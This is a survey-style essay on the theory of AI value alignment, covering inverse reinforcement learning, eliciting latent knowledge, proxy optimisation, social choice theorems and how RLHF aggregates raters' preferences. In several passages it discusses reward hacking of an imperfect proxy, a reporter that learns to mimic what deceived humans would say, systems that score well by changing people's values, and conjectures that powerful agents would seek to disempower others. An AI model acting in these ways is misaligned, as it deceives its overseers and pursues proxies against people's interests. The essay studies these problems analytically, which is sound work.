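Recent work clarifies what behaviour can reveal under each assumption. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result to environments with continuous states and actions, for people who balance reward against randomness. Their behaviour determines the reward up to shaping, except in situations they never reach. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data removes this ambiguity.

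Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Designers can narrow these to exactly one by adding an assumption, for example that one action has zero reward. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if the model of the person's behaviour is wrong, this may not be the reward function the person actually has.

People are also often still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. In general, an observer can infer only the learner's favourite action in each state, not how she ranks the others. If she is also Boltzmann-rational, the observer can bound the error in the inferred rewards, and the bound depends on how often she visits each state.

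Inference is even harder when people respond to each other. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), one player responds to another's strategy. If the responding player has three actions, the relative probabilities of those actions provide only two independent numbers, too few to determine a reward function with three unknown weights. The goal is therefore to find a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one.

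*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does infer part of the planner, namely a person's cost of attention. From the person's choices in two or more environments, it estimates the set of utilities and attention costs consistent with the data. It still assumes that the person chooses optimally given that cost, so the problem of the tea drinker remains.

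### Finding the diamond

Suppose a designer knows exactly what she wants, which is for a system to make as much diamond as possible. She can define diamond precisely as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The system, however, has learned its own model of the world, and that model may not contain anything labelled "atom". If it uses quantum physics, it may describe the world with mathematical objects that don't correspond neatly to individual atoms. Soares and Fallenstein call the task of locating the goal's concepts in such a model ontology identification. (An ontology is the set of things a theory treats as existing.)

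The problem also affects goals that a system learns from examples. If designers label parts of the system's current world model as good or bad, the labels may stop making sense when the system learns better physics. If they label its camera images, the system has to work out what in the world the labels refer to. A system that learned from pictures of happy people labelled "good" might build simple human-shaped robots that smile, much as in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. Soares and Fallenstein want systems to notice what the examples leave ambiguous and ask about it.

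A system's behaviour might reveal something about its model of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that reverses IRL by assuming that the agent's utility is known and inferring its beliefs. Suppose an agent scores points for cures and must choose between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. Its choice shows which value of the factor it considers more likely. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its score. If its choices are perfect, the model is exact. But the experimenter has to make those changes to variables she can already name, so the theorem does not show her which numbers inside a neural network represent diamonds.

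A more direct approach is to ask the system. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has, including when people can't check the answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated it with a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and put a screen displaying a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal predictions might reflect the theft even though the camera image looks perfect.

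Designers could use cases where they know the answer to train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter might learn to translate that state into an answer, or it might learn to predict what a person looking at the camera image would say. Both methods give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, so training can't distinguish them. They disagree only when people have been fooled. As with the tea drinker, a preference for simplicity may not help, since imitating a person may be easier than translating an alien model of the world.

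### Optimising an imperfect proxy

If designers can't recover the true reward function, they have to use a proxy, a measurable substitute. A proxy can go wrong even if it closely resembles the true reward. Suppose a tutoring program can divide its time between teaching, revision and games, and the true value of an hour of each is 2, 1 and 0. The proxy, a test score, gives 3, 1 and 0, so it ranks the activities correctly.

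| Policy | True value per hour | Proxy per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All revision | 1 | 1 |
| 45% teaching, 55% games | 0.9 | 1.35 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the test score and makes the pupil worse off.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as unhackable if no such switch exists. They proved that when an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equally good. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and two such sums with different relative weights always disagree about some small change. If the agent has only a limited list of policies, a proxy that loses some information can still be unhackable. For example, the test score would be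 unhackable if the tutor had to spend all its time on one activity.

This standard is demanding because it rules out every harmful switch, not only the ones an agent would make. Fully optimising the test score would lead to all teaching, which is also best for the pupil. The theorem therefore shows that a nearly correct proxy gives designers no general guarantee, but it doesn't show how much harm a given proxy will do. That is partly an empirical question. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a proxy at first improved true performance and then reduced it.

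### Whether preferences are the right target

All this work assumes that a person's values can be written as preferences, or as a reward function that produces them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A person's preference for one job over another doesn't show whether they are motivated by duty, ambition or fear, although the reason may matter for how to help them. People may also hold values they can't measure on one scale, as when choosing between law and music, so no single number represents what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead aligning a system with standards suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant.

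Preferences also change. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people describe their values differently depending on the order of questions. Großmann adds that AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them, for instance by making people more willing to let machines act on their own. A system could then score well by changing what a person wants.

One reply is that a helper doesn't need a complete or permanent account of someone's values. Google Maps suggests better routes without knowing why people travel. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a system doesn't need a deep understanding of psychology to guess that people care much more about whether human-shaped things are really human than about whether there is a breeze. The system could act on what it knows, ask about ambiguities that seem important, and revise its view when people correct it.

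This is a good reply for systems that do limited jobs and whose mistakes people can undo. It is weaker for a system that optimises hard, because the tutoring example shows that a small error in the weights can lead the system to recommend a harmful change. Such a system would also have to keep accepting corrections, so the reply depends on solving at least part of the corrigibility problem.

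## Classical theorems on combining many people's preferences

A system that knew exactly what each person valued would still have to choose when people disagreed. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly with elections in mind. Their results hold whether a committee, a government or a machine makes the choice.

### Majority cycles

Suppose three people rank three options.

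| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Among three voters, two can prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. The example has no Condorcet winner, which is what theorists now call an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes.

In such a case, whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

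### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked around 1950 whether some other method would do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, earlier writers had mostly studied one voting method at a time. Arrow started from conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods meet them. In their modern form, the conditions on a method for turning people's rankings into a social ranking are:

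- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works for every combination of rankings. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 combinations.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.
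- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all five.

A standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the social ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The Pareto condition makes the group of all voters decisive. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups within it until only one person is left.

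The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get A above B even when everyone else prefers B. Let its members rank A above B and B above C, and let everyone else put B first. The social ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C because everyone agrees on that, so it must put A above C. The others could have ranked A and C in either order, so by independence the group can always get A above C. Similar steps cover every other pair.

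The next step splits a decisive group into two parts. One part ranks the options ABC, the other BCA, and everyone outside the group CAB, as in Condorcet's paradox. The whole group prefers B to C, so the social ranking puts B above C. If it also puts B above A, the BCA voters have prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, A is above C, and the ABC voters have prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair, so it is decisive on all pairs. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

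The most disputed condition is independence. The Borda count, a popular method that violates it, gives an option points for its place on each voter's list. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD, with four points for first place and one for last. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A against B. (The usual way of training language models on human comparisons ranks answers much as a Borda count would, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain.)

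Critics reply that such information can be relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot.

### Strategic voting

The Borda example also shows how a voter can gain by lying. If the first voter's honest ranking is ABCD, that voter can get A elected by ranking B last. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he had designed his method for honest people.

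Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking under any method that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options could win and the method does not always pick one particular voter's favourite. The theorem does not show how often this happens or whether the voter would know enough to exploit it.

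Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they may not need to give people an incentive to be truthful. But this confuses Arrow's theorem with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about strategic voting. Arrow's proof takes everyone's ranking as given, and his presentation did not involve strategic voting. Arrow's theorem would therefore still apply to a machine that could read people's real preferences, even though the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would not.

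### What the escape routes cost

The smallest change is to relax the demand for a proper ranking. Strict social preferences must still be transitive, but ties need not be, so A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. Gibbard showed that every method this allows is an oligarchy, in which some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict social preference that goes against their own.

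Restricting the preferences people may have works better. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear wants it warm but prefers hot to cold. These preferences are called single-peaked because each bear has one favourite point on the line from cold to hot and likes the porridge less the further it is from that point in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the winner is the median voter's favourite. Here the winner is warm porridge, Baby Bear's favourite. Choosing the median favourite also gives the bears no reason to lie, because Papa Bear can't make the porridge hotter by exaggerating.

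The method fails when preferences don't fit on one line. With three options on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In Condorcet's paradox, each option is last on somebody's list, so no arrangement of the options on a line works. When people disagree about several things at once, such as the temperature of the porridge and its price, their preferences may not fit on one line either.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to ask people for more than a ranking. If they grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", one can order the options by median grade, and this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. If people might have very different standards, their grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility similar to Arrow's applies. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that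 measuring the strength of each person's preferences with numbers doesn't avoid the impossibility either, unless one can compare one person's numbers with another's, which Arrow thought was meaningless.

A method can also choose by lottery. Suppose nine people vote, two with the ranking ABC, four with BCA and three with CAB. A beats B by 5 votes to 4, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 2. Let $m(x,y)$ be the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A maximal lottery gives each option $x$ a probability $p(x)$ such that, for every option $y$,

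$$\sum_x p(x)\, m(x,y) \ge 0.$$

In other words, no single option beats the lottery by majority on average. Here the lottery picks A with probability 3/9, B with 5/9 and C with 1/9. A maximal lottery always exists, for the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has an unbeatable random strategy, and it picks a Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one. The drawback is that the outcome can depend on chance, and in a cycle a majority will prefer some other option to whatever the lottery picks. Lotteries don't stop strategic voting either. In 1977 Gibbard showed that if a random method never rewards lying and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, it amounts to choosing a voter at random and picking that voter's favorite option.

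One could also accept a method that usually works. If three voters each choose one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. With very many voters the figure is about 8.8%. Gil Kalai proved in 2002 that, for methods that satisfy independence and treat the options evenly, the chance of a cycle can get close to zero only if the method gets close to a dictatorship. Elchanan Mossel later extended this to other methods. These probabilities assume random rankings. Real preferences may produce far fewer cycles, or far more if someone picks the options to divide people.

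### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 is more encouraging. Suppose that each person's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the social preferences obey them too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference, the social utility function must be

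$$U = \sum_i w_i U_i,$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility function and $w_i$ is a fixed weight. If society also prefers any change that benefits someone and hurts nobody, the weights can all be positive.

This is because everyone's expected utility from a fair coin toss between two options is halfway between their utilities for the options, and the same is true of the social utility. By the indifference condition, the social utility depends only on the individual utilities. A rule that combines many utilities into one and preserves every such average has to be a weighted sum.

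Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's. Preferences among lotteries contain information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings of options leave out. Harsanyi also considered one fixed set of preferences, so his theorem places no condition on how the weights should change when people's preferences do.

It also doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ann values an open window at 1 and a shut one at 0, while Ben values an open window at 0 and a shut one at 2. With equal weights, the window stays shut. But multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged, and the sum then favours opening it. "Equal weights" means nothing until someone decides how Ann's units compare with Ben's. One convention sets everyone's worst available outcome to 0 and their best to 1, but this counts a person who finds a shut window slightly stuffy as much as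 one who can't breathe.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's sum leaves out fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the sum is the same whether a doctor gives it to one of them or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) make the related point in *Axiomatic Choice* that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome.

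### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, worked out what happens when two people who share a machine do not. They looked for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one person without making it worse for the other, where each person judges by their own beliefs. They proved that after observing $h$, the machine must choose the action that maximises

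$$w_1 P_1(h)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid h] + w_2 P_2(h)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid h].$$

$P_1(h)$ is the probability that the first person gave to those observations, and $\mathbb{E}_1$ is an average that uses the first person's beliefs. The weights therefore shift towards whoever predicted better. Suppose two people start with equal weights and give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it rains, the weights become

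$$0.5 \times 0.9 : 0.5 \times 0.1 = 9 : 1.$$

Both people have reason to accept this in advance, because it settles a bet that each expects to win. Suppose Alice and Bob will share a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the machine, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the machine gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, which is more than the 20 they would get from an even split. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that no machine with fixed weights can match this, however it breaks ties. Such a machine would either split the cake or favour the same person whatever the colour.

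However, Alice and Bob can't both be right about the chance of red. If the true chance is $q$, the bet gives them expected utilities of $30q$ and $30(1-q)$, which total 30 whatever $q$ is. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken, which economists call spurious unanimity.

The policy can also take all weight away from a person whose beliefs prove wrong. In a small grid-world experiment by Desai and colleagues, one person believed that the machine's moves always worked, and the other believed that one in five would slip. When the moves always worked, the machine first headed for the second person's goal. It turned towards the first person's goal after eight successful moves, when the relative weights had shifted by a factor of about six. In another run, the first move slipped. The first person had thought this impossible,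 so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

In a report published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee of this work doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one. The referee also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough. Critch and Russell acknowledge another demanding assumption, that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, each would probably learn from the other.

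### Impossible or merely slow

Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets all five conditions, so a faster computer would not help. Methods that meet only some of the conditions exist, but they can be slow to compute. The Kemeny method picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter puts a pair of options in the opposite order. For the nine voters above, it picks BCA, which has 10 disagreements, compared with 12 for CAB and 14 for ABC.

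Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible strict rankings, and twenty have more than two billion billion. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and optimisation software often finds the exact answer for dozens of options, especially when the voters largely agree. An easy way to get an approximate answer is to copy a randomly chosen voter's ranking, which on average produces at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. A computer can also find a maximal lottery efficiently. Computation is therefore a much smaller obstacle to combining preferences than deciding which conditions to give up.

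### Population ethics and the single objective

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed set of people, while other impossibility theorems concern choices that affect how many people will exist and how good their lives will be. Eckersley uses these population theorems to argue that an AI system should not make high-stakes decisions about human lives by using a single objective that ranks every outcome. His examples include autonomous weapons and systems that allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests.

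One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a cycle. Suppose a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero, and compare four populations.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people with welfare 100 |
| Q | The same million with welfare 101, and 200 million others with welfare 1 |
| R | 201 million people with welfare 2 |
| S | 201 million people with welfare 3 |

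Q seems no worse than P, because everyone in P is better off in Q and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q, because it has perfect equality and higher average welfare. S is better than R for everyone, so S is better than P. Yet many people think that P, where everyone flourishes, is at least as good as S, a huge population with lives barely worth living. Making the people in P happier doesn't remove this cycle, because a larger Q produces it again.

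Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people does not solve this, because their judgements about pairs of populations contain the same conflict. He also thinks it is irresponsible for designers to pick which principle to abandon when there is so little agreement. He recommends building uncertainty into the objective instead.

One way to do this is to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two comparisons in such a cycle undecided, because accepting all but one would imply the opposite of the last. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the $n$ comparisons in a cycle, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1, and at least one comparison must have a probability of $1/n$ or more of being wrong. For the four populations above, that means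 at least 25%. The system could then act only when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and ask for supervision otherwise.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and there is good reason to doubt the second, since an agent unsure of its goal may want resources and control to keep its options open.

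Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, reject the argument at an earlier stage by accepting that S is better than P. An agent that maximises total welfare ranks all four populations consistently. So a single objective is possible, but the theorem shows that any such objective conflicts with some widely shared intuition. Making the agent uncertain about moral theories may not avoid the conflict, because an agent that gives each theory a probability and maximises expected value still follows a single ranking. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that, when populations are large enough, such an agent tends to act as if it accepted a view close to the total view. Eckersley's proposal to ask for supervision avoids this, but it leaves the hard cases to people who have the same conflicting intuitions.

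### Whether idealised people would agree

Coherent extrapolated volition might avoid some of these problems because it relies on people's idealised wishes. Better-informed people would agree about more facts, which would leave a shared machine with fewer bets to settle. Discussion might also make their preferences easier to combine. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes moves a group closer to single-peaked preferences, which can prevent cycles even if people still disagree about which option is best.

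But none of these theorems implies that informed people want the same things. Alice and Bob could agree about every fact, including the colour of the cake, and each still want more of it. Arrow's theorem applies to idealised rankings as well as actual ones. Population ethicists know the arguments better than almost anyone, and they still disagree about which of Arrhenius's conditions to drop.

If the system could act only where extrapolated wishes were unanimous, everyone would have a veto, as in Gibbard's oligarchies. Yudkowsky's proposal to weigh strong wishes against weak ones avoids this, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show how to do that. The proposal also relies on idealised people agreeing on enough to guide a powerful system. Nobody knows whether they would, and we can't check directly because those people don't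 exist.

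## How language-model training combines preferences

Companies that train language models already have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Under idealised conditions, RLHF ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, though nobody designed it as a voting method.

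### From comparisons to a trained model

A rater sees a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every response $y$ a score $r(y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which derives the probability that a rater prefers one response to another from the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

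Equal scores mean that raters choose each response half the time, and a gap of 2 means that they choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each response has one score for all raters, so the method treats disagreement between them as random error about a shared opinion.

Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If this works perfectly, a response that originally had probability $\pi_0(y)$ ends up with a probability proportional to

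$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA. If raters compare every pair equally often, the win rates are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A wins both its pairwise votes, so it is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest sum. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. According to these scores, raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A. If the original model produced each response equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ raises B to 51% and A to 38%, while training with $\beta = 10$ raises B to about 95%.

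This happens because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual one. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher actual rate must have a higher score. The average win rate is also proportional to the Borda score, since a voter gives an option one Borda point for each option ranked below it. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF.

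There is a case for B, because no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness. It also gives too little weight to strong feelings, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, preference training for a student chatbot underweights a low-income minority who care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid.

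### Duplicates and dishonest raters

The ranking depends on which responses are in the data. Suppose the data contain four near-identical wordings of B, and raters split evenly between any two of them. A's win rates now add up to $4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0$, while each wording of B gets $0.4 + 1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.9$. A overtakes B although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this problem is more serious for them than for elections.

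In 2025, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a repair that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights, a slightly modified Bradley–Terry fit provably changes very little when someone adds a near-duplicate. But developers still have to choose a measure of similarity, and raters may disagree about whether two answers are "the same".

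Raters can also exploit the method by lying. If more than a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's sum falls below 1.2 and A wins, even if they answer truthfully about A.

### Counting majorities instead

One reply to the Borda result is that it assumes many raters judge every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF meets two majority criteria if a single person labels each comparison. It then picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, and follows the majority on every pair when the majority preferences form a ranking. With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so the sum of a response's win rates is the number of comparisons it won.

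Assuming a single label per pair is realistic when labelling is expensive, but that label may differ from what most people would say. In the example, suppose a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair. A wins both its comparisons with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle. So the theorem helps explain why RLHF follows the labels it receives, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model follows the majority of the population.

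Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win. In the example, A wins two, B one and C none, so training favours A. Whether training favours A or B can therefore depend on a step that developers may regard as removing noise from the data.

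### When one formula has to score every response

The results so far allow each response's score to be set independently. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has rated, so it computes scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, which it calls linear social choice. Each response has a list of features $x$, and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$. Each rater has their own weights $\theta$, and the aim is to find one set of weights for everybody.

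Ge and colleagues tested two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority votes on all pairs form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the method must produce it. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both axioms, and so can fitting with any of a broad class of convex loss functions, which measure how badly the scores fit the data. The Pareto failure is more surprising, because the Borda count itself never overrules a unanimous preference.

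Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single rater. In an example that fits their construction, the two features are detail and politeness, and the rater gives them weights of 0.5 and 1.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Value to the rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
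| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted reward ranks b above c, although the rater prefers c, because the overall size of the weights is limited, here to a vector length of 1. Responses a and b are far apart, and so are a and c, so the fit improves most when the model predicts those two comparisons confidently. To do this, the model puts almost all the weight on detail, and it gets the small difference between b and c wrong. With several raters, no one needs to impose a limit. Disagreement about a comparison has much the same effect, because a very confident prediction is badly wrong for some of the raters.

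More flexible formulas don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. For polynomials, they construct a new set of responses for each degree, with eight responses for a quadratic and more for higher degrees. Both results are worst-case, so they don't show how often large reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

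### Repairs for the axioms

Ge and colleagues found a method that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the remaining responses in order of their Copeland scores and picks the first one that some set of weights could put there without ranking any response above another that every rater prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates that this takes on the order of $m^2$ linear programs for $m$ responses. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, so the method is computationally tractable. But it assumes that each rater's ranking fits some set of weights, and using it would mean replacing the loss-based training that developers already use.

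Hollender and Kraiczy keep the same training method but change the data. They assume that the comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space, and that the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward trained on such data satisfies Pareto optimality, even for comparisons outside the data, but it can still violate majority consistency. The result gives developers a reason to balance their datasets, though they could only approximate this balance.

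Sometimes no set of weights can produce the required ranking. If a single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 for three responses, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, which are two of the six possible rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction, or slack, to each response's reward. In this example, a correction of 1.001 to the middle response puts it on top. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If the majority votes contain cycles, the program drops enough votes to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one.

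These corrections exist only for responses in the data, so they are useless for a new response. Nasipuri and colleagues have a second method that penalises mistakes by the linear part alone, which developers can use on new responses. On a real dataset about deliberation, it produced 16% fewer axiom violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. That is a modest gain, and most of the violations remained. (They also report a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' original proof, but say it can be corrected without changing the theorem.)

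### How often majorities form cycles

If the majority votes contain a cycle, no set of scores agrees with all of them. Cycles are fairly rare with three randomly ranked options, but a language model can give far more than three responses to a prompt.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied such cycles in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. They proved that, even with only three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Their model gives each response a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

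Liu and colleagues also proved that the chance of a Condorcet winner, whose existence might make a cycle among poor responses unimportant, goes to zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. This holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the others, provided all the weights stay within fixed limits as $n$ grows.

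That condition is plausible for a thousand equally good poems but much less so for a sum with one right answer, because adding more wrong answers hardly makes raters more likely to prefer one of them. The theorem gives good reason to expect cycles in matters of taste or opinion, but doesn't show how common they are in real preference data.

A better reward model can expose more of the contradictions that cycles create. Suppose each of three responses beats the next by two votes to one, in a cycle. To fit each majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of $\ln 2$, but the three gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, not $3 \ln 2$. This contradiction doesn't arise in a crude model that can't tell two of the responses apart, but such a model loses information. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into a part due to lost information and a part due to these contradictions.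 They found that richer features tend to lose less information but expose more contradictions. In their experiments on three real datasets, a model of intermediate size often had the smallest total error.

### Training against pairwise preferences

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses a rater would prefer. They then train two language models in a game where the goal of each is to produce the response that raters would prefer. At equilibrium, neither language model can do better by changing its behaviour.

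For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, so in the 60/40 example it always gives A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with RLHF using five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets the highest Borda score, 7 to blue's 6, but a majority like blue best, so a maximal lottery picks blue.

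Maximal lotteries don't change when someone adds an exact copy of a response, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change them, however close it is. Maximal lotteries also have the odd defect that a response can become less likely to be chosen after raters move it up their rankings.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose the 60% who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average values are 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Now suppose the first group instead values B at 0 and the second values A at 0.9. The averages become 0.96 for A and 0.40 for B. If people always pick the response they value more, the votes between A and B are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those votes can choose the response with the higher average in both.

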